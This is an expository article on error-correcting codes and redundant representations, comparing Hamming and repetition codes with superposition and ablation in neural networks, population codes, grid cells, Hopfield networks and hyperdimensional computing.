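# Error-correcting codes and redundant representations in neural networks

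## Codes, features and ablation: what is being compared

An error-correcting code adds extra symbols to data so that a reader can restore the original after some symbols have changed or gone missing. Disk drives, mobile phones and space probes all depend on such codes. An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units, whose settings come from training on examples rather than from a programmer. Researchers can often delete some of these units and the network's answers barely change. This tolerance for damage has led neuroscientists and people who study the insides of trained networks to borrow the language of codes. It is less clear whether coding theory explains the tolerance, partly because "code" and "redundancy" have exact meanings in coding theory but are used more loosely in research on networks.

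### Two small codes

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, came to error correction through unreliable computers. *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (1950) describes two relay machines with 8,900 relays in total, two or three of which failed each day. The machines could detect a failure but not repair it, so a computation left running over a weekend often stopped. Hamming wanted the machine to find the wrong digit and correct it.

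In coding theory, an encoder turns a *message* of k symbols into a longer *codeword* of n symbols. The *code* is the set of all allowed codewords. Its *rate* is k/n, the share of the symbols that carries information; the rest is redundancy. Some symbols are damaged in transmission. An *error* changes a symbol without marking its position, whereas an *erasure* removes a symbol at a known position. The *decoder* is the rule that recovers the message from the damaged codeword.

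The number of errors and erasures a code can correct depends on its *distance*, the smallest number of positions in which two of its codewords differ. If the distance is 3, a pattern with a single error differs from the true codeword in one position and from every other codeword in at least two, so a decoder that picks the nearest codeword recovers the true one. Erasures are easier to correct. If two symbols are missing, only one codeword can match the remaining symbols, because two codewords that both matched would differ in at most two positions. In general, a code of distance d corrects any pattern of fewer than d/2 errors, or any d − 1 erasures.

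The simplest code of distance 3 is the *repetition code*, which sends every bit three times and so has a rate of 1/3. To send the four bits 1000, the sender transmits 111 000 000 000, and the decoder takes a majority vote within each triplet.

Hamming's seven-symbol code protects the same four bits with only three extra bits. In the version in MacKay's (2003) information theory textbook, these are parity bits, and each is set so that a group of four positions contains an even number of ones. The groups are positions 1, 2, 3 and 5, positions 2, 3, 4 and 6, and positions 1, 3, 4 and 7. The message 1000 becomes 1000101. If noise flips the second bit, the decoder receives 1100101. The first two groups now contain an odd number of ones, so their checks fail, while the third group still contains an even number. Only position 2 is in both of the first two groups but not the third, so the decoder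 flips it back. Each single-bit error, including an error in a parity bit, produces a different pattern of failed checks.

The same checks can also recover erased bits. If positions 1 and 2 of that codeword are erased, the last group is missing only position 1, which must be a 1 to make the count even. Position 2 is then the only unknown in the first group, and it must be a 0.

| | Threefold repetition | Hamming (7,4) |
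|---|---|---|
| Symbols sent for four message bits | 12 | 7 |
| Rate | 1/3 | 4/7 |
| Distance | 3 | 3 |
| Errors it always corrects | 1 | 1 |
| Erasures it always corrects | 2 | 2 |
| Message bits still wrong when noise flips 10% of symbols | about 3% | about 7% |

The last row shows that distance alone doesn't determine how many wrong bits remain after decoding. The Hamming code gives the same guarantee as the repetition code with fewer symbols, but it leaves more wrong bits at this noise level. If any two bits in its block of seven are flipped, the decoder fails to correct them and alters a third. The repetition code can correct up to four errors if each falls in a different triplet, but two errors in the same triplet produce a wrong bit. The damage a code survives therefore depends on where the errors fall as well as how many there are. The same distinction applies to networks, so random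 faults and a researcher's deliberate choice of what to remove are different tests.

Neither code is much use when the data must arrive almost free of errors. With one symbol in ten flipped, a repetition code needs about sixty copies of each bit to reduce the error probability to 10⁻¹⁵. According to MacKay, engineers before 1948 widely believed that the rate of any code would have to fall towards zero as the required reliability rose. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, proved that every noisy channel has a capacity, and that at any rate below it there are codes that make the error probability arbitrarily small. The channel that flips a tenth of its bits has a capacity of about 0.53, so in MacKay's example two unreliable disk drives can achieve the reliability for which repetition needs sixty. The blocks must be long, so that each extra symbol helps to protect many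 message bits.

A *good code* is a family of codes whose rate and correctable share of errors per block both stay above some fixed positive value as the codes get longer. Repetition codes are not good, because their rate falls to zero as the number of copies grows. Hamming codes are not good either. Longer ones have rates close to 1 but still correct only one error, a vanishing share of the block. Choosing codewords at random usually produces a good code, but decoding it efficiently is difficult, because the obvious method compares the damaged pattern with every codeword, and the number of codewords doubles with each added message bit.

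A network that protected its contents by copying them would need neurons in proportion to the number of copies. A network that used something like a good code could withstand the loss of a fixed share of its neurons with a fixed proportional overhead. Both would look redundant in an experiment that deleted neurons one at a time.

### Neurons, features and superposition

A *neuron* in an artificial network takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple function to produce its *activation*. A common choice of function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A *layer* is a set of neurons that take the same inputs. We can treat a layer's activations as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

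Most language models use an arrangement of layers called the transformer. For each piece of text, roughly a word, the transformer keeps a running sum of numbers, the *residual stream*. An *attention head* brings in information from other positions in the text and adds it to this sum. An MLP layer, an ordinary block of neurons, works on one position at a time and adds its output to the sum. After the last layer, a read-out turns the sum into a score for every possible next word. Because every component adds its output to the same sum, a later component can use the output of any earlier one, and several components can add the same information.

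A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes features as directions in activation space. Each active feature contributes its direction, scaled by its strength, and the activation pattern is the sum of these contributions. This is a hypothesis, but a good deal of evidence supports it, and most of the work on redundancy inside networks assumes it.

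A layer can have at most as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has neurons. A network in *superposition* represents more features than that, so some of their directions overlap. An active feature then produces a weak false signal, called *interference*, on the features it overlaps with.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest example, which has two features and one dimension. Each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other, and the layer stores the single number h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder reads f₁ as the positive part of h and f₂ as the positive part of −h. This works perfectly when at most one feature is on. When both are on, h is zero and the decoder reports that both are off. This error has probability p², so at p = 0.05 it affects one input in four hundred, and the decoder accounts for about 95% of the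 variance of each feature. The best linear decoder accounts for half, however rare the features are. What a layer holds therefore depends on the decoder used to read it. This is also true of larger examples. According to the survey, a linear decoder needs a width that grows nearly with the square of the number of features active at once, while a more sophisticated decoder can use a width roughly proportional to that number.

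Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements on its own. They trained small networks to compress synthetic features into a narrower layer and then reconstruct them with a ReLU. With five features, two dimensions and inputs in which many features were active at once, the network kept the two most important features and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning mostly zero, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a regular pentagon. In a pentagon, each active feature causes a false reading of about 0.31 on its two neighbours and a negative one on the two features opposite. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative offset, learned in training, suppresses the positive ones. Without the ReLU, superposition gave no benefit. Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", but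 their experiments show that gradient training on a simple task is enough to produce superposition.

Evidence that a network uses superposition is not, on its own, evidence that it protects its features against errors. Superposition does resemble an error-correcting code in that its directions are spread far apart, as codewords are, and the ReLU cleans up a corrupted reading. But in the two-feature example, the input with both features on and the input with neither produce the same h, so two messages share one codeword and the distance between them is zero. There is also no redundancy, because losing that one number loses both features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats superposition as a form of compression and defines it as encoding beyond the limit at which features stop interfering. Compression removes redundancy, while an error-correcting code adds it. A network could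 do both, as a telephone does when it compresses speech and then protects the compressed bits.

In papers on neural networks, "code" often means only the assignment of features to neurons. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) use the word in roughly this sense in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, where they use the signs of a small network's weights to identify which combinations of neurons carry which feature. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, gives examples simple enough to test against the definitions above. Four on-off neurons can label sixteen coloured shapes if each pattern of activity stands for a different one. This representation is as distributed as possible, but its distance is 1, so a single misfiring neuron turns one coloured shape into another. If each coloured shape has its own neuron instead, three quarters of the sixteen neurons' capacity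 is redundant. The distance still rises only to 2, which is enough to detect a single error but not to correct it.

Spreading a feature over several neurons also doesn't protect it by itself. For example, two features can be stored on two neurons, one each, and the arrangement then rotated by 45 degrees so that both neurons respond to both features. The features are still perpendicular, and a linear decoder still reads them perfectly. Deleting one neuron from the original arrangement removes one feature and leaves the other intact. After the rotation, the same deletion makes the old decoder return half of each feature mixed with half of the other. This damage is less abrupt and may look like robustness if average performance is measured, but no decoder can recover the two separate values from the one number left.

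### What an ablation measures

Researchers use *ablation* to find out what a component of a network does. They replace the output of the component, which may be a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer, and see what changes. Zero ablation replaces the output with zero, mean ablation with the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation with its output on some other input.

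The choice of ablation method can greatly affect the result. If a head adds the same fixed vector to the residual stream for every input, later layers will have adjusted to that vector during training. Zero ablation may therefore do great harm, even though the head conveys nothing about the input. Mean ablation leaves the vector in place and has no effect. Resample ablation keeps the replaced value within the component's normal range, but it may also introduce specific false information, such as a person's name from a different sentence.

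Because the residual stream is a sum, a component's output reaches the final read-out both directly and through the layers in between. The component's *direct effect* is what it adds to the right answer's score along the direct path, compared with a replacement output. If c is the component's output, c′ the replacement, and u the direction in which the read-out measures that score, the direct effect is u · (c − c′), ignoring a rescaling step that most transformers apply before the read-out. The *total effect* is the change in the score after c′ replaces c and every later component runs again on the altered stream.

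Suppose a head adds 2 points to the score of the right answer and a later head adds 1. When a researcher ablates the earlier head, the later head receives a different input and adds 2.5. The ablated head's direct effect is 2 points, but its total effect is only 0.5. Researchers call this kind of offset self-repair. They cannot tell from these numbers alone whether the later head restored lost information or just behaved differently on an unusual input.

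### Where the comparison is loose

*Combinatorial Neural Codes from a Mathematical Coding Theory Perspective* (Curto, Itskov and colleagues, 2013) described the correspondence for the brain. The codeword is the ideal response of a group of neurons to a stimulus. Noise makes some neurons fire when they should be silent and others fail to fire. Interactions within the network act as the decoder if they move the activity back to the nearest ideal response. The table adapts this scheme to artificial networks.

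| Coding theory | Neural network | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Message | The features active on an input | Researchers have to infer the features |
| Codeword | The activation pattern for those features | Activations are graded, and many patterns lie close together |
| Channel noise | Interference, or damage to neurons | Interference depends on the input and is not random |
| Erasure | Ablation of a component | Later layers receive no notice of the gap |
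| Decoder | Later layers or the read-out | Training shaped them for a task, and nobody designed them to repair damage |
| Rate | Information represented per unit of capacity | The figure depends on the choice of features and on precision |

Graded values cause the most trouble in practice. Two activation patterns will usually differ at least slightly in every neuron, so counting the positions where they differ doesn't show how similar they are, and one has to use lengths or angles instead. To apply the theory as it stands, Curto and colleagues set a threshold and recorded each neuron as on or off. In an artificial network, thresholding could discard much of what the later layers use. Graded values also change what counts as success, because a language model can tolerate a slightly wrong activation without any part of the network having to restore it, as long as the right word keeps the highest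 score.

Engineers choose the messages and the encoding when they design a code, but in a trained network both are unknown, and the choice of features to study affects whether the network appears redundant. Two neurons that look like copies of one feature may represent two related features that usually occur together, in which case the apparent redundancy comes from the data. Even when the encoding is known, redundancy does not guarantee error correction. Curto and colleagues modelled neurons that each respond to a region of the stimulus space and found that their joint code was highly redundant, yet much worse at exact error correction than random codes of the same size, length and sparsity. The gap closed when the researchers counted small errors in the decoded stimulus as acceptable.

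Ablation is only a partial match for erasure, because an erasure decoder is given the positions of the missing symbols. If three neurons each carry the value 6 and the read-out averages them, zero-ablating one lowers the average to 4. A decoder given the position of the ablated neuron would average the other two and return 6. A read-out that took the median would also return 6, without needing the position. The effect of ablation therefore depends on the read-out, and training may or may not have produced one that can recover the value. Resample ablation is even more like an error, since the false value looks normal. By the distance rule, a code that is guaranteed to fill in any two missing symbols may be guaranteed to correct only one wrong symbol.

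Two empirical questions remain. The first is whether trained networks have code-like redundancy at all, with activation patterns far enough apart that later layers can correct a damaged one, preferably using fewer neurons than plain copying would. The second is whether such redundancy explains why ablations so often have small effects. A component whose removal changes little may have been one symbol of a well-protected codeword, it may have contributed little in the first place, or later components may have changed their output once it was gone. The total effect of a single ablation is equally small in all three cases.

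## Population codes: averaging many neurons, and the stronger code of grid cells

Neuroscientists studied redundancy in the brain long before anyone looked for it in language models. A neuron in the visual cortex fires a different number of spikes each time an animal sees the same picture, yet the animal sees much the same thing. The usual explanation is a *population code*, in which many neurons jointly represent one quantity and whatever reads them combines their activity, most simply by averaging it.

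### Averaging and shared noise

Suppose S neurons all carry the same value, each disturbed by noise with variance σ² (the average squared error). If the noise is independent across neurons, the errors partly cancel, and the mean has a variance of σ²/S. The average of a hundred neurons is then ten times as precise as a single neuron. This is a repetition code with graded symbols, and it is just as inefficient. Using a hundred neurons instead of one adds only a little more than three bits, and the information per neuron falls towards zero as the population grows.

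The result is worse if the neurons share some of their noise. Let r be the correlation between the noise in any two of them. The variance of their sum then contains S terms of σ², one for each neuron, and S(S − 1) terms of rσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by S² gives

variance of the mean = σ² × (r + (1 − r)/S).

Adding neurons shrinks the second term but does not change the first. We can split each neuron's noise into a part common to all the neurons, with variance rσ², and a private part, with variance (1 − r)σ². Averaging over more neurons cancels more of the private noise, but the common part is the same in every neuron, so averaging does not reduce it.

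With r = 0.1 and a hundred neurons, the variance is 0.109σ², about the same as for nine independent neurons. Adding more neurons can never make the average more precise than that of 1/r independent neurons, which is ten in this case. The table gives the number of independent neurons that would match the precision of the correlated population.

| Neurons averaged | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
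| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 |

Real neurons do share noise. In *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994) recorded pairs of neurons while repeatedly showing the same stimulus, and found an average correlation of 0.12 between their spike counts. Even with a correlation this small, a plain average over any number of neurons is no more accurate than an average over about eight independent ones. This limit could explain why trained observers are often no better at detecting a small change in a stimulus than a single one of their neurons, even if the brain can average over thousands of them.

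### Which correlations do harm

This ceiling applies to averaging, but a brain can combine neurons' responses in other ways. Abbott and Dayan (1999), in *The Effect of Correlated Variability on the Accuracy of a Population Code*, pointed out that the effect of shared noise depends on the neurons' *tuning*, which is how each neuron's mean response changes with the stimulus. For example, two neurons might respond to the tilt x of a bar and share a noise e. If one fires at 20 + x + e and the other at 20 − x + e, half the difference between them is exactly x, because the noise cancels. Their average is 20 + e, which doesn't depend on the tilt at all. If both neurons fire at 20 + x + e instead, no read-out can separate x from e.

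Subtraction also cancels shared noise in large populations. If half the neurons add to a sum and the other half subtract from it, dividing the result by the number of neurons, S, gives a variance of σ²(1 − r)/S, so a positive correlation makes the result slightly more precise than independent noise would. Abbott and Dayan calculated the best precision any unbiased read-out could reach under three models of noise. In all three, this limit grew in proportion to the number of neurons, except in special cases such as neurons that all had the same tuning. Correlation sometimes lowered precision, notably when only neurons with similar tuning shared noise, but even then it did not usually stop precision from growing as neurons were added.

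Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, identified the kind of noise that does. When a stimulus changes slightly, each neuron's mean response changes by an amount given by the slope of its tuning, which is large for some neurons, small for others and negative for others again. Noise that moves the neurons up and down in exactly these proportions is indistinguishable from a real change in the stimulus. It produces what they call *differential correlations*, in which the covariance of two neurons is proportional to the product of their slopes. If this noise is equivalent to the stimulus jittering with variance ε, and each neuron would otherwise contribute an amount c of information, the best estimate from N neurons has variance

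1/(cN) + ε.

Like the formula for the average, this one has a term that shrinks as neurons are added and a term that stays constant. But this formula holds for the best linear read-out, so no choice of signs can get below ε.

Such noise comes from the neurons' input. Cortical neurons receive their input from a smaller population, and *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* notes that they must inherit its noise along with its signal. A code can protect a message only from errors that occur after encoding. This error occurs before encoding, so the decoder can at best recover the wrong message.

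Moreno-Bote and colleagues expect differential correlations to be very small and masked by harmless ones, which makes them hard to measure directly. It is easier to check whether information levels off as the population grows. *Information* here means linear Fisher information, the inverse of the smallest variance that an unbiased linear read-out can achieve. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations shows signatures of information-limiting correlations*, recorded 273 to 386 neurons at once in the primary visual cortex of mice watching drifting stripes. Each added neuron contributed less information than the one before. When the researchers shuffled the trials separately for each neuron, which preserves its tuning but destroys the correlations, information grew linearly with the number of neurons. They fitted the formula above to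 the unshuffled data and estimated that tens of thousands of neurons, out of the hundreds of thousands in the area, would hold 95% of the information about the stripes' direction.

A much larger dataset now suggests otherwise. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, analysed recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in each of five mice. The strongest noise patterns overlapped with the direction in which the stimulus moves the responses, but not closely enough to impose a limit on information. In the mouse they describe in most detail, information grew roughly as the square root of the number of neurons, so four times as many neurons gave about twice the information.

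Both conclusions are extrapolations. Kafashan and colleagues projected from a few hundred neurons to tens of thousands by assuming that each neuron adds a fixed amount of information apart from the shared error. Moosavi and colleagues assumed that the power laws they fitted hold in larger populations, though they acknowledge that information must eventually stop growing because the retina supplies a limited amount. It's therefore uncertain where the limit lies, or whether the visual cortex is large enough to reach it. Both studies are still clear evidence that its neurons duplicate one another, because information grew more slowly than the population.

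This redundancy makes a population very tolerant of losing neurons. Suppose that 20,000 neurons carry 95% of the information available in an area of 200,000. Deleting a random half of the area would then remove only about half a percent of the information, according to the formula of Kafashan and colleagues, provided the read-out adjusted to the remaining neurons. But the redundancy does not remove the error that the neurons share, so an experimenter who only deleted neurons could easily mistake such a population for a well-protected code.

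### Redundancy without much error correction

Measurements of information also don't show how far apart the activity patterns are, which determines whether a code in the strict sense can correct errors. Curto and colleagues addressed this in the simulations mentioned in the previous section, which used neurons with *receptive fields*. A receptive field is the set of stimuli a neuron responds to, such as a range of orientations or a patch of floor.

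In a simple case, 75 receptive fields lie along a line, and each overlaps only with its immediate neighbours. As the stimulus moves along the line, the first few neurons go through the patterns 1000, 1100, 0100, 0110, 0010 and so on. The population has 149 patterns in all, enough for a little over seven bits, so about 90% of its capacity is redundant. Yet successive patterns differ in only one neuron, because a small movement of the stimulus crosses the edge of only one field. If the first neuron fails to fire when the pattern should be 1100, a decoder cannot detect the error, because the result, 0100, is the correct pattern for a stimulus slightly further along.

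Curto and colleagues generated a hundred codes of 75 neurons with broader fields on a line, and another hundred with fields on a plane. They sent 10,000 codewords from each through simulated noise, in which a neuron was more likely to miss a spike than to fire wrongly, and decoded the results with the best available method. For comparison, they shuffled the ones and zeros within each codeword, which kept the number of codewords and the number of active neurons in each the same. Decoding recovered the exact codeword less than 80% of the time for the receptive-field codes at every noise level tested, but nearly always for the shuffled codes when false firing was rare.

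When a receptive-field code fails, however, it usually returns a neighbouring stimulus. For stimuli on a line, the two kinds of code performed equally well once errors of up to about 5% of the stimulus range were accepted. This tolerance is plausible, since people misjudge orientation by roughly 4 to 12 degrees out of 180. The shuffled codes fail less often, but their wrong answers can lie anywhere in the range. They also lose the geometry of the stimuli. In a small example with ten neurons, distances between patterns correlated at 0.46 with distances between the stimuli they represented, and shuffling reduced the correlation to 0.09.

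Curto and colleagues suggest that the redundancy in receptive-field codes serves mainly to preserve these similarities rather than to correct errors. The two goals conflict, because a code needs patterns that are far apart to correct errors, but similar stimuli need patterns that are close together if the code is to preserve their similarity. Placing similar stimuli close together would suit an artificial network that generalises from one input to similar ones. Redundancy has other uses too. *Redundant representations are required to disambiguate simultaneously presented complex stimuli* (Johnston and Freedman, 2023) shows that a brain which represents position in both its visual and its auditory areas can use the overlap to match a sound to the object that made it.

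The comparison also favoured the shuffled codes in one respect. Random codes are hard to decode, and Curto and colleagues acknowledge that the shuffled codes might do much worse with a decoder that neurons could plausibly implement.

### Grid cells: position as a set of remainders

*Grid cells*, in the rodent entorhinal cortex, form a code that looks more like something an engineer would design. Each cell fires when the animal is at any one of many points that form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. The cells belong to a handful of groups called modules. Lattices in the same module have the same spacing but are shifted relative to one another, and different modules have different spacings. A module therefore gives the animal's position only within one cycle of its lattice, as the minute hand of a clock gives the time only within the hour.

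Burak, Brookings and Fiete (2006), in *Triangular lattice neurons may implement an advanced numeral system*, proposed interpreting the modules as a *residue number system*, which represents a number by its remainders after division by several fixed numbers. In one of their examples, a few remainders are enough to uniquely identify any number up to 1,007,760.

Remainders can also reveal errors. On a track 30 cm long, with positions from 0 to 29, three modules with periods of 5, 6 and 7 cm represent position 17 by the remainders 2, 5 and 3. If noise changes the last remainder to 4, the smallest number that fits all three is 137. That is far beyond the end of the track, so at least one remainder must be wrong. The error is easy to detect because a small change in one module has produced a large, impossible change in position.

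Three modules are not enough to locate the fault, because positions 17 and 11 each match two of the three remainders. Adding a fourth module with a period of 11 cm resolves the ambiguity.

| Period | Remainders of 17 | Remainders received | Remainders of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | **4** | 4 |
| 11 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Position 17 now matches three remainders, and position 11 matches only two. The same correction works for any position and any single faulty module. If two positions shared two remainders, the distance between them would be a multiple of both periods, so at least 5 × 6 = 30 cm, and the track is too short for that. Any two positions therefore differ in at least three of the four remainders. In the previous section's terms, the code has distance 3, so it can correct one wrong module or fill in two missing ones. The code is redundant because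 the four modules could label 2,310 positions and the track needs only 30.

Real modules are noisier than this, because each is likely to be slightly wrong all the time. Sreenivasan and Fiete (2011) analysed this case. Each module supplies a *phase*, the fraction of a cycle that the animal has covered, and the animal's position determines all the phases. As the animal moves, the set of phases traces a line that wraps repeatedly around the space of possible phases. In *Fault-Tolerant Neural Networks from Biological Error Correction Codes*, Zlokapa and colleagues (2022) used grid codes to build networks that tolerate faulty neurons. They describe the wrapped line as a bundle of parallel strands and the design of the code as a packing problem, because the code can tolerate more noise when the strands are further apart. Noise usually pushes the phases off their strand, and a decoder can move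 them back to the nearest one. If the noise is large enough to push them to another strand, the decoder picks a position far from the true one.

Ten grid-cell modules with periods of about 20 cm could encode position on a track 10 m long. If a single module's phase estimate is off by 5% of a cycle, the position error is 1 cm, provided that the other modules together identify the right cycle. The same neurons could instead form a classical population code, in which each has a single receptive field and the cycle covers the whole track. There would then be ten times as many neurons to average over, so the phase error would fall to 5%/√10, or 1.6%, but on a 10 m track that is 16 cm. Lengthening the track increases the classical error in proportion, while the grid error stays at 1 cm as long as there are enough modules to tell the cycles apart.

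Sreenivasan and Fiete derive this in general. For the same number of neurons with independent noise, and equally wide tuning relative to the cycle, the grid code's Fisher information is (R/λ)² times that of the classical code, where R is the range to be covered and λ is a typical period. The range that the modules can cover without ambiguity grows exponentially with their number, so the advantage can too. The code needs more than one period, because with only one, every cycle would produce the same activity. A population whose neurons each have a single receptive field, with widths that vary across neurons, performs about as badly as the classical code, so the advantage does not come from having fields of several sizes.

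The difference matters most when noise enters repeatedly. Sreenivasan and Fiete treated the brightness of each pixel in photographs, from 0 to 255, as a position to encode. The grid code had 18 modules of 50 neurons each, with periods from 10 to 78, and the classical code used the same 900 neurons. They added noise to the encoded images and decoded them, then repeated this for twenty rounds, each starting from the previous result. The classical code left the images badly degraded, while the grid code kept them close to the originals. Their settings imply a typical error per round of about six brightness levels for the classical code, and at best about 0.6 for the grid code. The same would apply to any computation with many noisy steps, since small uncorrected errors add up.

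Some of these figures need care. *A principle of economy predicts the functional architecture of grid cells* warns that Fisher information can greatly overstate the precision of neurons with several peaks, because it measures only small errors and does not account for jumps to the wrong cycle. Sreenivasan and Fiete acknowledge that the grid code falls short of this ideal, since it trades some local precision for the ability to correct large errors. They report that simulations with a maximum-likelihood decoder, which does make such jumps, agree with their predicted scaling.

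Vágó and Ujfalussy (2018), in *Robust and efficient coding with grid cells*, found that the choice of periods matters a great deal when there is no noise. But with realistic noise and a realistic number of modules, even randomly chosen periods gave nearly the best possible capacity, so evolution may not have had to find periods with no common factor, like those in the example above.

There is less evidence that the brain exploits the code in full. *Distance by de-correlation* (2025) argues that elaborate schemes for decoding grid cells make assumptions that the anatomy may not satisfy, and proposes a simpler way to read distances from grid cells. The code also does not protect against every error. Hardcastle, Ganguli and Giocomo (2015) found that grid cells drift as an animal walks, and that the error builds up until the animal reaches a wall. If all modules drift together, as they would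 if the animal misjudged its speed, their phases still agree on a position, but the position is wrong. As with differential correlations, the noise has moved the population from one valid codeword to another, so correcting the error requires outside information, such as contact with a wall.

### Networks that decode themselves

All of these comparisons assume a decoder, which also needs neurons. The obvious way to decode grid cells is to have one cell for each position, connect it to the grid cells that fire there, and take the position of the most strongly driven cell. But this requires as many cells as there are positions, which is exponentially more than the number of grid cells.

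A *Hopfield network* uses the same neurons to store patterns and to repair them. Each neuron is either on or off, and the connection between any two has the same strength in both directions. The neurons update one at a time, each adding up its inputs and switching on if the total exceeds a threshold, or off if it doesn't. Each update either lowers a quantity called the *energy* or leaves it unchanged, so the network eventually settles into a stable state. If the connections make a stored pattern one of these stable states, the network can start from a damaged copy and settle into the original. Hyperdimensional computing, the subject of the next section, uses a similar component called a clean-up memory.

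Hopfield networks have low capacity as codes. A network of N neurons can store only about N patterns of the user's choosing. A thousand neurons can therefore store about a thousand patterns, enough to encode a ten-bit message, and the rate (message bits per neuron) falls towards zero as the network grows. In a good code, the number of codewords grows exponentially with the code's length.

Chaudhuri and Fiete (2019), in *Bipartite expander Hopfield networks as self-decoding high-capacity error correcting codes*, first tried building a known code directly into such a network. They used Hamming's seven-bit code, with one neuron per bit and an energy that rises with each failed parity check. All sixteen codewords became stable states with the proper distance between them, but the network often corrected errors wrongly.

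The damaged word from the previous section shows why. Noise had turned 1000101 into 1100101, which failed the first two checks and passed the third. Flipping bit 2 repairs both failed checks and restores the codeword. Flipping bit 5 or bit 6 repairs only one of them, and flipping bit 3 repairs both but breaks the third check. All four flips lower the energy, and the network cannot distinguish the correct one. If it flips bit 3 and then bit 7, every check passes and it settles at 1110100, the wrong codeword. Hamming's decoder avoids this because it uses all three checks at once, whereas each neuron in the network responds only to its own inputs. Chaudhuri and Fiete found that the network almost always decodes longer Hamming codes incorrectly. The codewords must therefore be far apart, and the available decoder must also be able to find the nearest one.

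They changed the code to suit the decoder. The new network has two layers. The input neurons hold the pattern, and the second layer is divided into many small groups, each of which checks a handful of input neurons. Within a group, each neuron responds most strongly to one permitted combination of inputs, such as one with an even number of ones, and inhibits the rest of its group. When the inputs match a permitted combination exactly, one neuron silences the others and the group's energy is low. When they match none, several neurons receive equal drive and the energy is higher.

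The wiring between the layers forms an *expander graph*, in which any small set of input neurons connects to many different checks. For instance, four neurons with three connections each might reach twelve separate checks. Sparse random wiring usually has this property. Because of this property, when a small fraction of the inputs is wrong, most of the checks connected to the wrong inputs contain only one error, so they fail. Wrong neurons therefore tend to have more failed checks than satisfied ones, unlike correct neurons. Flipping a neuron when most of its checks fail lowers the energy and usually removes an error. Each neuron can do this using only its own inputs, which was impossible with the Hamming code.

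Chaudhuri and Fiete prove that the number of stable states grows exponentially with the size of the network, and that the network corrects errors in a fixed share of its input neurons. This makes it a good code in the sense defined earlier, and the network does its own decoding. In simulations with 0.95 parity checks per input neuron, a thousand input neurons had about 2⁵⁰ stable states, enough for a fifty-bit message. A parity check on six inputs needs 32 checking neurons, so most of the network's neurons correct errors rather than hold the pattern.

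This construction suggests what to look for in a real network. Chaudhuri and Fiete predict that a small core of neurons will respond reliably to a given input. They expect many others to be active briefly while the network corrects an error, and these neurons to differ from one repetition to the next. Within the core, pairs of neurons should look unrelated, with structure appearing only in larger groups. In an ordinary feedforward network, signals pass through each layer once, so the network would have to spread such corrections over successive layers.

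Such a network also cannot store an arbitrary set of exponentially many patterns, because each stable state has to satisfy all the checks. Chaudhuri and Fiete suggest that natural images might have suitable structure, since each object or light source in a scene constrains only a small part of the image. Alternatively, they suggest, the brain might use the stable states as labels for other patterns. It is still an open question which natural inputs fit the scheme or could be made to fit it.

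## Hyperdimensional computing: random vectors as codewords

Choosing codewords at random usually gives a good code, but it is very hard to decode. *Hyperdimensional computing* also uses random codewords, but keeps them few enough that a computer can compare a damaged pattern with every one. Each symbol, such as a word or a colour, gets its own random vector with thousands of components, and simple arithmetic combines these vectors to represent sets, sequences and records. In *Holographic Reduced Representations*, Plate (1995) developed an early version so that neural networks could represent structured information such as sentences. In *Hyperdimensional Computing*, Kanerva (2009) presented the approach as a possible model of computing in the brain, partly because it tolerates the failure of components well.

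### Random vectors are far apart

Kanerva's examples use vectors of 10,000 bits. Two random vectors of this length differ in about 5,000 places, with a standard deviation of 50. Fewer than one in a million possible vectors lie within 4,760 places of a given one, so a system can assign a new symbol a random vector without checking it against the existing ones.

Suppose noise flips a third of the bits in one vector. The result differs from the original in 3,333 places and from every other stored vector in about 5,000, a gap of 33 standard deviations. A decoder that picks the nearest stored vector will almost certainly be right. The distance rule from the first section guarantees the correction of only about 2,300 errors, because the closest pair in a list of a million random vectors will probably differ in about 4,650 places. The decoder can usually correct more because random errors hardly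 ever move a vector towards another codeword.

This robustness requires a lot of redundancy. Picking one symbol out of a million takes about 20 bits, so the 10,000-bit vectors have a rate of 0.2%. When noise flips a fifth of the bits, Shannon's theorem allows a rate of up to 28%, or about 2²⁷⁸⁰ codewords, but no decoder could search a list of that length.

### Adding a hundred vectors together

The arithmetic is easier if bits are +1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0. *Bundling* represents a set of symbols by adding their vectors, component by component. In the sum of 100 random vectors with 10,000 components each, every component is a whole number, typically around 10 above or below zero.

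We test whether a symbol is in the bundle by multiplying each component of the sum by the matching component of the symbol's vector and averaging the 10,000 results. If the symbol is in the bundle, its vector contributes 1 at every component, because +1 and −1 both square to 1. The other 99 vectors contribute random signs, which add up to noise with a variance of 99 at each component. Averaging over 10,000 components reduces this variance to 0.0099, so the symbol scores 1, give or take about 0.1. A symbol that is not in the bundle scores 0, also give or take about 0.1.

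The ratio of signal to noise is therefore about 10. *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2018) shows that for large bundles the ratio is √(N/M), where N is the number of components and M the number of items. The same formula holds for several versions of the scheme, with signs, real numbers or complex numbers as components.

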